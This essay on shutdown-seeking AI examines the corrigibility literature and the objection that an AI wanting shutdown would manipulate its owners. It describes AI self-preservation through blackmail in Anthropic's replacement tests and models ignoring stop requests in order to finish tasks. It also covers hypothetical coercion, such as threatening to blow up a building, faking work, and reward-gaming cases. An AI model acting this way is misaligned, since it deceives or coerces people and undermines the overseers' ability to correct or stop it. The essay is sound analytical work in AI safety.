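# Would an AI that wants to be shut down manipulate people into doing it? The objection to shutdown-seeking AI and Goldstein and Robinson's replies

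## The proposal: an AI that wants to be shut down, and a button locked in a safe

Shutdown-seeking AI is a proposal in AI safety to build artificial agents whose only final goal is to be shut down, and to make them work for it. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson introduce it in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) with the example of a safe. Suppose people worry that an AI will learn to hack. They give it the goal of pressing a shutdown button, put the button in a safe with a cryptographic lock, and offer the AI access to it in exchange for completing tasks.

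An AI that cannot break the lock does its work because that is the only way to reach the button. If it has learned to hack, it takes the quicker route of cracking the code, pressing the button and shutting down. Its owners lose the use of the system but learn that it could hack. If all goes to plan, they learn this before it has hacked anything else.

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and a *sub-goal* is something it pursues as a means. For the AI in the example, shutdown is the final goal and the assigned work is a sub-goal. Goldstein and Robinson call the barriers around the button an *unfriendly environment*. In such an environment, something in the AI's surroundings or design prevents it from shutting down before it develops a dangerous capability, and ideally only until then. The safe is also a *tripwire*, because an AI that gains the dangerous capability uses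 it to shut itself down.

The barrier can vary with the danger. If people fear an AI that can get onto the internet, they can store the shutdown protocol on a website. If they fear that a robot will escape its room, they can put a clearly marked shutdown button outside the door. The 2023 draft of Goldstein and Robinson's *Shutdown-Seeking AI* let the AI shut down if, and only if, it developed a dangerous capability. Taken literally, that would rule out opening the safe as a reward for work. The published version drops the "only if" and explicitly allows shutdown once the AI has achieved enough of what people asked for.

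Goldstein and Robinson call the general strategy *beneficial goal misalignment*. The more familiar strategy is to give an AI goals that match human goals, which are hard to state and hard to reach. Here the makers give the AI a goal they do not share, which is easy to state and reach but useless to them by itself. They benefit by arranging things so that the AI must do something useful to reach its goal.

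### Why most goals count against shutdown

The proposal is odd because most goals seem to give an AI a reason to avoid being shut down. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who restates the idea in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), starts from Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A sufficiently intelligent machine whose objective is to fetch coffee will understand that it fails if someone switches it off first, so disabling the off-switch becomes a sub-goal. Russell makes the same point about curing cancer and calculating the digits of pi. The general claim that very different final goals lead to the same few sub-goals is called *instrumental convergence*.

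The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) breaks the argument into three steps in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. For a wide range of goals, survival raises the chance of success. Agents with those goals are therefore likely to pursue survival, and so they are likely to avoid shutdown. But an agent may have many final goals at once, and respect for what people want may be among them. Survival can serve one goal without serving the whole set, so the conclusion doesn't follow unless we also know the agent's other goals and how much weight they have.

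Tests of current models give some support to each side. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recorded tasks, gave seven language models a tool for checking that a request was genuine, and measured how often the models failed to comply. The failure rate was 0.8% on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers, though one model reached 11.7% on the second set. Some models continued even after confirming that the request was genuine. In about a quarter of the failures on the developer sessions, the model's stated reason was that the task came first, which is a small-scale version of Russell's coffee example. That may not have been the real reason, and these models mostly stop when told. The worry is about agents that pursue a goal more single-mindedly and more capably.

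The same means-end reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion when an agent's final goal is to be shut down. Such an agent has reason to survive only while its shutdown button is out of reach, and it presses the button if it has access to it.

### What the goal is supposed to buy

Goldstein and Robinson claim three benefits. One is that the goal is easy to put into words and to reward. Nobody knows how to define human flourishing for a machine, whereas "shut down" could mean that the system's use of computing power falls below some threshold. Rewards for more ordinary goals go wrong in well-known ways. An AI that was supposed to stack Lego bricks was rewarded for the height of the bottom of the second brick, so it flipped the brick over instead of stacking it. Another AI, which was supposed to pick up a ball, learned to hover its hand where the people watching would think it had succeeded.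 The shutdown goal can also be used for any kind of task, since a user who controls the shutdown command can require the AI to complete the task first.

The next benefit is that an AI that has succeeded in shutting down cannot keep acting to make sure it has succeeded. An AI with a different goal might. Suppose an AI maximises expected utility, never gives probability zero to anything that might be so, and values only having made at least a thousand paperclips. After making a thousand, it makes more in case it miscounted. At a million it is 99.999% confident, but it still has a little to gain from one more check. Changing the goal to *exactly* a thousand stops the overproduction, but the AI can go on recounting. Goldstein and Robinson call this *entrenchment*, and the danger is that the AI uses up resources until it is competing with humanity for them.

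The AI could still be dangerous before it presses the button. It might fear that people would respond to one failed attempt by blocking all later ones, and so disempower them first. Goldstein and Robinson answer that people would be likely to resist a takeover, so trying to shut down directly is more reliable, and that people who noticed the takeover could let the AI shut down.

Commenters on their draft raised a harder case. People can switch a machine back on, so an AI that wants to be off for good has a reason to make sure nobody is left to do it. Goldstein and Robinson worry more about an AI that wants only a temporary shutdown, because it might set up defences to protect itself while it is off. They think an AI that wants permanent shutdown has less reason to entrench itself. The commenters seem to have the stronger argument, because shutdown ends all further action but doesn't limit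 how thoroughly an AI prepares for it. The benefit looks most secure for an AI that wants to stop and does not care what happens to it afterwards, which is a more specific goal than "be shut down".

The last benefit is that a shutdown-seeking AI acts as a tripwire. Once an AI is deployed, its developers would have to keep checking whether it has learned to hack or to get online. A shutdown-seeking AI does part of that checking for them, since it would reveal such an ability by using it to shut itself down. Goldstein and Robinson doubt that the shutdown goal gives an AI much extra reason to learn hacking, because hacking helps with most goals, and they would rather an AI that can hack use the ability to shut itself down. They concede that a tripwire does little against an AI that never acquired the shutdown goal and only behaves well during testing.

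Eric Zhang (2023) posted a similar idea, *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, on the forum LessWrong on 19 May, shortly before Goldstein and Robinson's draft appeared there. The title refers to a cartoon creature that exists to complete one task and then vanishes. In Zhang's version the operators normally shut the AI down, but it can also shut itself down by solving a "tripwire problem". He wanted several such problems for different dangers. One might be invisible to any system that does not understand its own situation, so solving it would reveal that the system has this understanding. Zhang also lists doubts, beginning with whether a suitable problem exists. The problem might be so easy that every useful AI solves it, or so hard that an AI becomes dangerous before it can. The safe has the same difficulty, because opening its lock has to be harder than the assigned work and easier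 than doing serious harm.

### Getting the goal into the machine

All of this assumes someone can build an AI with this goal. Goldstein and Robinson suggest using reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Developers would put a shutdown button in the training environment and give the agent a large reward every time it pressed the button.

They also take a more theoretical route from Martin, Everitt and Hutter's *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016). That paper is about AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of an agent that can learn any computable environment, and a simpler version that already knows how its environment behaves. It defines death as the environment sending the agent no further observations or rewards, so that the agent can take no more actions. The agent values an action by the expected rewards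 that follow it, weighted by how soon they come. No rewards follow certain death, so the value of a fatal action is exactly 0, without anyone having to choose that number.

The theorem for an agent that knows its environment then follows in a few lines. Suppose one available action is certainly fatal, and so worth 0. If rewards are never negative and some other action is worth more than 0, the agent avoids death. If all rewards are negative, every action that leaves a chance of survival is worth less than 0, so the agent takes the fatal one.

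So moving the rewards from the range 0 to 1 down to the range −1 to 0 turns a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one. Adding the same number to every reward normally leaves behaviour unchanged because it shifts the value of every option equally, but here the value of dying stays at 0. An agent that expects 0.8 at every step rates living at 0.8 and dying at 0. Subtracting 1 from each reward lowers the value of living to −0.2, which is now worse than dying. The reversal disappears if the designers include death in the agent's model as a state with its own reward and shift that reward too.

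Martin and colleagues thought this could serve as a tripwire, since a suicidal agent would destroy itself once it became competent enough instead of improving itself further. But their agents are incomputable, so no one can build one. They also warned that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to die is a significant design challenge.

Much simpler agents show the same effect. Many programs that learn by imitation treat the end of an episode as worth 0, and *DERAIL* (2020) includes a three-state test that exposes the resulting bias. The right policy is to keep going when every reward is +1 and to leave when every reward is −1, and a biased learner does well on one version and badly on the other. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that an agent whose rewards are always negative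 fails to learn its task when the episode can end in more than one way. Such an agent tends to take the quickest exit, even if it has nothing to do with the task. *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* (2026), a post on the blog Slime Mold Time Mold that makes much the same proposal as Zhang's, cites an agent that killed itself at the end of the first level of the game Road Runner to avoid losing in the second.

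These agents learned that ending an episode earns reward in one particular game, which is very different from wanting to be shut down in any situation. The pseudonymous writer Gwern made this objection in a comment on Goldstein and Robinson's draft, arguing that a general-purpose model would learn to press the button in the world where pressing it earns reward, and would have no reason to look for one anywhere else. Goldstein and Robinson's side replied that agents built on language models can be given the goal in English. Conitzer gives a reason not to rely too heavily on this. A prompt is only one of the things that shape a model's output, and a model previously trained to complete every objective might put off its shutdown until it had finished its other work.

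Even an agent that generalises well may have learned the wrong goal. It may value pressing the button rather than shutting down, which would give it a reason to disconnect the button so that it can press it and stay on. Conitzer points out that aiming for shutdown itself is also risky, because an agent could shut itself down by blowing up the world. He suggests making the goal "to press the button and thereby shut itself down". This avoids both problems in theory, but doesn't make it easier to train an agent to have the intended goal.

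Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a different failure. Rewards learned from human choices tend to credit steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself, because people choose promising steps. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a learned reward of this kind climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there, collecting reward for being nearly done. In a thought experiment where the goal is shutdown, steps towards it earn a little reward and reaching it ends the reward, so the agent may do best by approaching its off-switch forever. Keeping every reward below zero, as in the 2016 theorem, would remove the incentive to linger, but a reward function learned from people's choices isn't guaranteed to stay negative.

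But suppose training works and the AI wants exactly what its makers intended. In one of Goldstein and Robinson's examples, which involves no lock, the AI's final goal is to be shut down, but it obeys human commands and its owners have ordered it not to shut itself down. The order serves as a tripwire for disobedience, the capability the owners fear, because an AI that learns to disobey will shut itself down. Until then, it can reach its goal only if its owners withdraw the order or shut it down themselves.

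## A button only humans can press: where the objection comes from

Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that an AI that wants to be shut down but can't press the button itself has a reason to manipulate its owners. It can do the work they asked for and hope they press the button, or it can deceive, annoy, harm or threaten them until they do. *Manipulation* here means any way of getting people to shut the AI down other than doing the work.

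The objection predates the proposal. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) ask how to build a capable agent that has no incentive to resist correction. They call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It must also repair its safety measures or report when they break, and stay correctable as it changes itself or builds other systems. They study a shutdown button as a small version of this problem, but do not expect anyone to fit one to a real agent.

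### Three steps and a fixed payoff

In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent sees what they did and acts again. If they don't press it, the agent follows a normal utility function, which is the programmers' first and possibly flawed attempt to write down what they want. If they do press it, the agent gets a fixed payoff *c* for shutting down and a smaller one for carrying on, so it shuts down. The problem arises at the first step, when the agent can still influence whether the programmers press the button.

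Soares and colleagues want a utility function that meets five requirements. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button. It should have no incentive to stop anyone from pressing the button, and none to press it itself or otherwise cause it to be pressed. It should build successors and helpers only if they also obey shutdown commands. In all other respects, it should pursue its normal goals.

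Suppose the agent's normal act is worth *v* if no press follows, and leads to a press with probability *p*. A manipulative act is worth less, *w*, but leads to a press with a higher probability, *q*. The agent prefers to manipulate when

*qc* + (1 − *q*)*w* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*v*,

which is the same as

*c* > [(1 − *p*)*v* − (1 − *q*)*w*] / (*q* − *p*).

Because *q* is larger than *p*, the right-hand side is always finite, so some value of *c* is high enough to make manipulation worthwhile. This is Theorem 2 of the 2015 paper.

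In an invented example, normal behaviour is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and there is a 10% chance that someone does. If *c* is the payoff from shutdown, the expected utility of normal behaviour is 9 + 0.1*c*. Manipulation is worth 8 without a press and raises the chance of one to 90%, so its expected utility is 0.8 + 0.9*c*. The two are equal when *c* is 10.25, and above that the agent manipulates. When *c* is 20, manipulation has an expected utility of 18.8 and normal behaviour 11.

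Theorem 1 covers the opposite case, in which *c* is too low and the agent will give up some utility to stop people from pressing. If the example also includes an act that is worth 9.5 and rules out a press, the agent prefers that act to normal behaviour whenever *c* is below 5. Between 5 and 10.25 the agent has no reason to cause or prevent a press, but that range depends on how much utility it would lose by doing so. As that loss shrinks, both limits move towards 10, which is exactly what the agent can get if nobody presses. Soares and colleagues suggest setting *c* to that value. A more capable agent will presumably lose less by manipulating people, so *c* has to be most exact for the agents that people have most reason to worry about.

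Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, shows the same balance in a simulated car factory. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to end petrol production, after which it does better to build electric cars. It can give up a tenth of its output to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without lobbying, people press the button after six time steps. The agent doesn't lobby when an electric car built after the press also earns 2. If that car earns 1.5, the agent lobbies for delay. If it earns 3, the agent lobbies from the start and people press the button after three steps. Holtman's agent plans perfectly and doesn't learn, so the simulation confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show what a trained system would do.

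### Harm as a way to get a press

In the factory, the agent lobbies people to press the button. Soares and colleagues warn of a worse possibility, that an agent "might end up executing intentionally harmful actions" to convince its programmers to press it. People install a shutdown button so that they can stop a system that behaves badly, so an agent that strongly wants the button pressed and can't reach it has an obvious reason to behave badly.

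In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) gives a milder example set on a grid of tiles. An agent on its way to a target has to cross a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request. If the agent earns a reward for accepting requests, its best policy is to loop back over the tile until it triggers one. The designers wanted the agent to accept shutdown when asked, but the reward also gives it an incentive to cause the request.

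An agent can make people more likely to press the button without manipulating them, as Soares and colleagues point out. It might, for example, honestly report its own fault. In his version of the problem, Thorstad drops the requirement that an agent not cause shutdown requests, because he doesn't assume it is bad for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. That seems right for an agent that encourages shutdown because of the catastrophe. But it doesn't help the case for a shutdown-seeking AI much, since such an AI wants people to press the button whether or not anything is wrong.

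A pure shutdown-seeker is the limiting case of Theorem 2. Soares and colleagues consider an agent that also has normal goals, which manipulation would set back. If shutdown is the only thing that counts, *v* and *w* are both zero, so the agent compares 0.9*c* with 0.1*c* and prefers manipulation for any positive *c*. It takes whichever act makes shutdown likeliest, however much damage that act does along the way. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves more generally that agents that prefer a pressed button will try to cause the press even if they don't maximise expected utility.

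But this doesn't prove that a shutdown-seeker will manipulate people. The agent in the example has only two options, and neither lets it get the button pressed by finishing its work. If finishing the work led to a press with probability 95%, the agent would do the work. The theorem shows that the agent has no internal reason to avoid manipulation, so whether it manipulates depends on whether people can make honest work more likely to get the button pressed.

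### Making the agent indifferent

Soares and colleagues would rather remove the incentive to manipulate than restrain an agent that has it. They explore *utility indifference*, a method their co-author Armstrong (2010) introduced in a paper of the same name. Armstrong imagines someone in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A very capable AI would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it would probably leave the detonator alone, because a plan with fewer steps is less likely to fail.

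Armstrong gets this indifference by shifting utilities. He considers all the possible worlds that share a history up to some chance event. For each world where the event happens, he subtracts the average utility of those worlds and adds the average utility of the worlds where it doesn't. The two groups then have the same average, so the agent is indifferent to how likely the event is. Much of the method's appeal is that nobody needs to understand the original utility function to use it.

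In the 2015 model the event is the press. If people press, the agent gets its shutdown utility plus a correction term, which depends on its first act:

correction = (expected normal utility, given no press) − (expected shutdown utility, given a press).

The first part compensates the agent for what it would lose by shutting down, and the second cancels what it would gain, so it has no reason to prevent or cause a press. In the earlier example, the correction for normal behaviour is 10 − *c*. A press is then worth *c* + 10 − *c*, or 10, the same as no press. Manipulation is worth 8 either way. The agent therefore behaves normally regardless of *c* and of how likely each act is to lead to a press. It still shuts down when people press the button, because by then the correction is fixed and can't affect its choice.

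A fixed payoff of 10 for shutdown would keep the agent indifferent only while normal operation was also worth 10. Soares and colleagues imagine an indifferent agent that wins the lottery and then has a reason to prevent shutdown, because it has more to lose. If its prospects got worse instead, it would have a reason to seek shutdown. The correction term adjusts as the agent's prospects change.

### Unstoppable machines and a coin toss

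However, an agent corrected to be indifferent behaves as if it believed that nobody will ever press the button, so it puts no effort into preparing for a press. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the software for the heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines stop on command takes any extra effort, the agent won't do it. Suppose that leaving out the stop command saves 0.01 units of normal utility and makes a shutdown 1,000 units worse. The correction subtracts the expected shutdown utility, so the 1,000-unit loss cancels out and the agent gains 0.01 units by leaving the command out.

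The button itself is no safer, because an indifferent agent is neither for nor against keeping it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple form of indifference and raises the possibility that an agent could reuse the button's resources for a slight benefit. Even with Holtman's improved correction, the simulated factory agent pressed the button or permanently disabled it when doing so raised that step's output by 1%.

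The other defect gives the agent a reason to manipulate again. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, it expects 5. It could also build an arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The corrected agent values each act by what it expects *given that the button isn't pressed*, and once the arm is in place, no press means that the coin landed heads. So it values building the arm at 10 and builds it. The arm shuts the agent down on tails but doesn't make heads any more likely.

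The arm and coin examples are harmless, but Soares and colleagues draw two worse cases from them. An agent that can't reach its own shutdown button could commit to doing something destructive whenever it gets what it regards as bad news, so that people press the button in exactly those cases. And if people tended to shut it down after what it regards as very good news, it would have an incentive to change those people.

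Holtman simulated a version of the coin case in which the agent can bet one step's car production, either doubling it or losing it all. An arm presses the button after a loss. Without any correction, the agent declined the bet at a 60% chance of winning and took it at 70%. With the 2015 correction, it took the bet at every chance tested, down to 30%.

The 2015 correction also fails when the agent can foresee the press. The correction uses the value of normal behaviour given no press, which is undefined if the agent is certain that a press is coming. Armstrong warned in 2010 that this would mean dividing zero by zero, and recommended using something like a quantum measurement as the event. People are easier to predict, and Holtman's agent knew exactly when they would press. When Holtman set the undefined value to zero, the agent lobbied for delay.

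Several later methods try to repair these faults. Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might help with the coin. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) apply this idea to a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. The robot learns that it can sell more drinks by giving everyone a wristband. One remedy is to base its reward for a sale on whether the customer *would* have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identity cards, because the robot can't influence that. But a shutdown button is supposed to respond to what people actually do, and Armstrong and O'Rourke say this remedy doesn't suit cases where people want to use an event to control the agent, for which they offer a second method.

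In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) discuss another repair, *causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent plans for two possible worlds, one where something outside its control sets the button to "pressed" and one where the button is set to "unpressed" in the same way. It therefore has a reason to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building unstoppable machines. The agent gains nothing by using the arm, because forcing the button to stay unpressed doesn't make the coin land heads. But causal indifference gives the agent no incentive to keep people properly informed, so they may not know when they ought to press the button.

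Researchers disagree about how much of the 2015 problem remains. Holtman calculates the correction from the moment of the press instead of one step earlier, and proves that the resulting agent meets all five requirements in a large class of simulated worlds. But the proof assumes that the agent loses some utility by pressing or disabling the button. When the agent could build an arm to press the button without losing utility, it still took bets that were better than even and let the arm press the button if it lost. Carey and Everitt conclude that no earlier algorithm meets all of the broader, informal conditions for corrigibility. Hudson claims to have a method that meets four of the five requirements, and an extension that meets the remaining one, about successors. The method lets the agent refuse shutdown without penalty, scores each act as if the agent were going to refuse, and adds a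 small bonus for accepting. Since the agent can refuse without penalty, it has no reason to give up utility to avoid shutdown in any other way, and the bonus then leads it to accept.

### Goldstein and Robinson's comparison

Goldstein and Robinson write that the main advantage of utility indifference over their own proposal is that it "avoids manipulation". This overstates the advantage. Indifference removes the incentive in Theorem 2, where the agent gives something up to make a press more likely, but Soares and colleagues found that it leaves the incentive in the coin example. Indifference is still an improvement, because an indifferent agent has an incentive to manipulate only when it can arrange a press after bad news or prevent one after good news, while a shutdown-seeking agent always wants a press.

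Goldstein and Robinson think their proposal is easier to build than indifference, which requires a precise balance between shutdown and the agent's other goals. They expect that balance to be considerably harder to train than the shutdown goal alone. The narrowing range between 5 and 10.25 supports this view. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe indifference methods as fairly simple changes to a reward, which can be used even when the reward is too complex for people to understand. But these changes have to use the agent's own estimates of what will happen, and it isn't obvious how to extract those from a trained network. If the agent has an explicit utility function and world model, the advantage of Goldstein and Robinson's proposal is much smaller.

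Both proposals also need a definition of shutdown, and a threshold on computing power may be too simple. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent halfway through putting up a building might endanger people nearby if it immediately stopped controlling its machinery, but would need to keep running for days if it had to take the building down first.

Goldstein and Robinson admit that successors are a problem for their approach as well as for indifference. A shutdown-seeking AI that has to produce paperclips before it may shut down might build helpers that don't want to shut down. They reply that the AI would face the same risk as a human developer, since a helper could learn the wrong goal, and so would probably choose the safe option of building a shutdown-seeking helper. But the AI cares only about its own shutdown, so its reason to avoid helpers that would interfere with that doesn't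 extend to helpers that are dangerous to people, and a helper that frightened people into pressing the button would serve its goal.

They also accept that a shutdown-seeking AI may not be corrigible. If people tried to replace its goal with another, it might resist, because an AI without the shutdown goal is less likely to shut down. They argue that it would still be safe, since it would always let people turn it off. Its owners would correct a mistake by switching it off and building a new one. That could work well enough, provided the AI does nothing terrible to get itself switched off.

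Goldstein and Robinson read the manipulation objection in two ways. It may mean that the AI is unsafe, because it harms people to get them to press the button, or that it is useless, because the manipulation works and people keep shutting it down before it has done anything for them. They note that the two readings combine into a dilemma, in which a shutdown-seeking AI is either unsafe or not useful. If its owners press the button at the first sign of trouble, the next AI learns that a little trouble is enough, but refusing gives the AI a reason to try something worse.

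## Disturbing pictures and a threatened building: do the replies make the AI safe?

In the mildest case of manipulation, which Goldstein and Robinson raise themselves, people ask a shutdown-seeking AI for cute pictures of animals, and it makes disturbing ones so that they will turn it off. Goldstein and Robinson think the fault lies with the owners, not the goal, because the owners built the unfriendly environment badly and left the AI an easier route to shutdown than doing the work. Any dangerous capability could cause the same trouble. An AI that learned to hack, for instance, might use that skill to annoy or scare its owners into shutting it down.

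Goldstein and Robinson next reply that this failure is safe. The owners are left with some disturbing pictures and an AI that is off, and they can start again with a new version for which making disturbing pictures is a worse way to get shut down than making cute ones. One way to do this is a *slow shutdown*, in which the owners respond to misbehavior by cutting the AI's computing power until it is almost off, leaving it too little to keep manipulating them or to speed up the rest of the shutdown. The AI may then judge that doing the work is the better way to reach its goal.

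Finally, Goldstein and Robinson say that a decisive objection would have to show that nobody can design an effective unfriendly environment. They are open to that possibility, especially for superintelligent AI, but doubt that it would be easy to argue for. People would get better at designing environments each time an AI set off a tripwire, and they could get help from shutdown-seeking AIs they had already vetted.

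### What a slow shutdown is worth

A slow shutdown could deter misbehaviour, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the AI values a prompt shutdown at 1, a slow shutdown at 0.6 and staying on at 0. Doing the work brings a prompt shutdown with probability 0.7, and misbehaving brings a shutdown with probability 0.95. If both shutdowns are prompt, the AI misbehaves. If misbehaviour brings only a slow shutdown, its expected value falls to 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, which is less than 0.7, so the AI does the work.

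If the task is harder and the AI's work has only a 0.3 probability of success, the AI again does better by misbehaving. To deter it, the owners would have to make a slow shutdown worth less than about 0.32 to the AI. A commenter on the 2023 draft expected most important tasks to be like this, because the work people most want from a very capable AI, such as automating safety research, is far easier to fail at catastrophically than to complete successfully.

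The AI may also doubt that its owners will stick to the slow shutdown. Let *r* be the probability that they give in and shut it down at once, assuming that they shut it down at all. Misbehaviour is then worth

0.95 × [*r* + 0.6(1 − *r*)] = 0.57 + 0.38*r*,

which is more than 0.7 when *r* is above about 34%. Owners who are looking at disturbing pictures can probably hold out, but they might not if lives were at stake.

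Even an AI that starts with the work may not stick to it. If it tries the work and misbehaves only after failing, its expected value is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.57, or about 0.87, compared with 0.7 from work alone. The slow shutdown makes misbehaviour worse for the AI than working, but still better than staying on. If the AI failed, the owners could deal with this by giving it another task it had a good chance of completing.

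It is also unclear why a slow shutdown would be worth only 0.6. If a full shutdown follows, the AI loses only time. An AI that doesn't care when it is shut down loses nothing, so misbehaviour is worth 0.95 again. An AI that discounts the future by 5% a day values a shutdown ten days away at about 0.6. For one that discounts by 0.1% a day, the shutdown would have to be about 510 days away for its value to fall that far.

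Making the AI impatient strengthens the penalty, but it also makes long tasks less attractive. If the work takes 20 days, the AI that discounts by 5% a day values it at about 0.25, and a slow shutdown would have to last about 26 days, rather than ten, to deter the AI.

If the owners leave the AI almost off indefinitely, its computing power stays just above what Goldstein and Robinson would count as shutdown. An AI that had learned the goal exactly would care about the difference between this state and shutdown, but one that had learned something vaguer, such as using very little computing power, might value a slow shutdown at 0.9. Misbehaviour would then be worth 0.855 to it, more than doing the work.

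A footnote in the 2023 draft described a different penalty. It distinguished a "happy" shutdown, which the AI wants, from a "sad" one, which it wants to avoid, and gave each its own button. Owners could threaten a manipulative AI with the sad one. This threat doesn't depend on the AI's patience, and the designers can make the penalty as large as they like. But the AI would then have a reason to stop people from pressing the sad button, which is the problem the shutdown goal was meant to remove.

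### Blocking a search for ways to do harm

In 2015, Soares and colleagues argued against patches of this kind, such as adding penalties for deception and manipulation to an agent's utility function. An agent that still gains by misleading its programmers will look for unusual ways to influence them that don't meet the definition of deception. A slow shutdown has the same weakness, because it lowers the payoff only from misbehaviour that the owners recognise. The AI could fake the finished work, or fake a fault in itself that seemed to call for a prompt shutdown.

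Their objection applies even if the agent never finds a way round the penalty. They think programmers who build systems to "conduct searches that will harm us if they succeed" have already done something wrong, even if the programmers expect the search to fail. They compare it to a toaster design that burns the bread, which shouldn't be fixed by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They also warn that an AI smarter than its makers might get round limits the makers thought were very solid.

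Goldstein and Robinson could reply that their AI has no wish to hurt anyone and that, in a good environment, doing the work is its easiest route to shutdown. But the AI still has to search through the routes to find the easiest one. A better reply is that nobody has a finished design that avoids this search. Utility indifference, the alternative in 2015, left an incentive to manipulate in the coin example. The toaster argument is a good reason to prefer an agent with no incentive to manipulate, if someone can build one, but it does not prove that restraining the incentive will fail.

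### The threat to blow up a building

In the forum discussion of the 2023 draft, one commenter raised a much worse case, in which a shutdown-seeking AI threatens to blow up a building unless people shut it down. The commenter compared this to a person provoking the police into shooting them, and saw no compelling reason for such an AI to stop at threats. As long as it could do further harm, the more harm it did, the stronger people's reason to switch it off would be. It would only need to leave enough people around to do so.

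Another commenter replied that any AI whose goal depends on what people do has a reason to threaten them, so people should commit to shutting down a shutdown-seeking AI as soon as it makes a plausible threat. They would lose the use of that AI, but the loss would push developers to build better ones.

The first commenter answered with the example of an AI that wants to make staples and threatens to blow up a building unless it gets $100 for a staple factory. People will respond by trying to switch it off, and it can't make staples while it is off, so the threat could keep it from getting what it wants. A shutdown-seeking AI gets what it wants if people switch it off, whether they do so to defend themselves or to give in. People also have a better reason to comply with its threat, because switching it off is itself what stops the harm, whereas anyone who pays the staple-maker has to hope that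 it keeps its side of the bargain. This in turn gives the shutdown-seeking AI a better reason to make the threat.

The rejoinder seems right about the incentives, except that the prospect of shutdown deters the staple-maker only if it would otherwise keep running. An AI that already expects its owners to replace it has little to lose by threatening them.

Tests in 2025 put language models in roughly that position. The AI company Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails implied that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. According to Anthropic's report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, it did so in 84% of runs even when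 the emails described the replacement as more capable and sharing the model's values. Fortune (2025) gives blackmail rates for several companies' models: 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

These models used coercion to *avoid* shutdown, the opposite of what a shutdown-seeking AI would want. The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* also reports that, according to Anthropic, the model could only choose between blackmail and accepting its replacement. A shutdown-seeking AI in a well-built environment could do its work instead. So the tests are evidence that models can use threats when they have few alternatives, but not that a shutdown-seeking AI would choose threats over work. Thorstad is generally cautious about experiments on resistance to shutdown. In another such experiment, models kept solving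 problems after being warned that requesting the next problem would switch them off. Three leading models stopped resisting when they were told how to let the shutdown happen.

### Giving in at once

A policy of giving in to threats at once has some merit. If the AI is sure that a plausible threat will work, it has no reason to carry the threat out, and the ability to make one becomes another tripwire. But people have to find the threat plausible, and the AI might convince them by blowing up something smaller first. Switching off the AI also doesn't always end the danger. A bomb on a timer will still go off, and a helper program that the AI has started may keep running.

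The policy also undermines the slow shutdown, because owners who give in to threats at once cannot draw out the shutdown after every kind of misbehaviour. In the earlier example, disturbing pictures that reliably bring a slow shutdown are worth 0.57 to the AI. A threat that is just as likely to bring a shutdown, and makes people give in at once nine times out of ten, is worth 0.57 + 0.38 × 0.9, or about 0.91. The AI would therefore prefer making the threat to doing the work, and doing the work to making the pictures. A penalty that deters small misbehaviour can still leave the AI with a reason to do something much worse.

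The owners could also respond to threats with a slow shutdown, cutting the AI's computing power before it can act. That works if the AI has to act to set off the explosion, but not if it has to act to prevent it, and a capable AI would have a reason to set up the threat the second way.

A commenter on *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* pointed out that people are making a threat too, since they keep the AI running until it does what they want. Some theories of rational choice recommend being the kind of agent that refuses such demands. If people could predict that the AI would refuse, they would have no reason to build it, and an AI that wants not to exist would prefer not to be built. Zhang, the post's author, answered that an AI capable of this reasoning should be shutting itself down anyway. The commenter replied that the AI already needs some of this reasoning to see that finishing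 a task will get it shut down.

The commenter was confident that offering shutdown in exchange for work would fail. Using the goal as a fire alarm made more sense to the commenter, who still did not think it would work. Under that plan, developers would train increasingly capable AIs and stop when one managed to shut itself down. Zhang thought the fire alarm was a better idea than the original proposal and needed fewer assumptions. But the argument against the exchange depends on a disputed theory of choice. An AI that already exists and chooses whichever action will get it shut down has good reason to do the work.

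### When people can try again

Owners can fail safely and try again if the harm is small, reversible and noticed. Disturbing pictures meet these conditions, because people can delete them and change the environment. A destroyed building does not, and the AI's later shutdown makes little difference to the victims. The draft said that successful manipulation would do people no significant harm, because the AI would shut down. The published paper drops that claim and relies on better environments. This is an improvement, because the harm comes before the shutdown and may be what leads people to shut the AI down.

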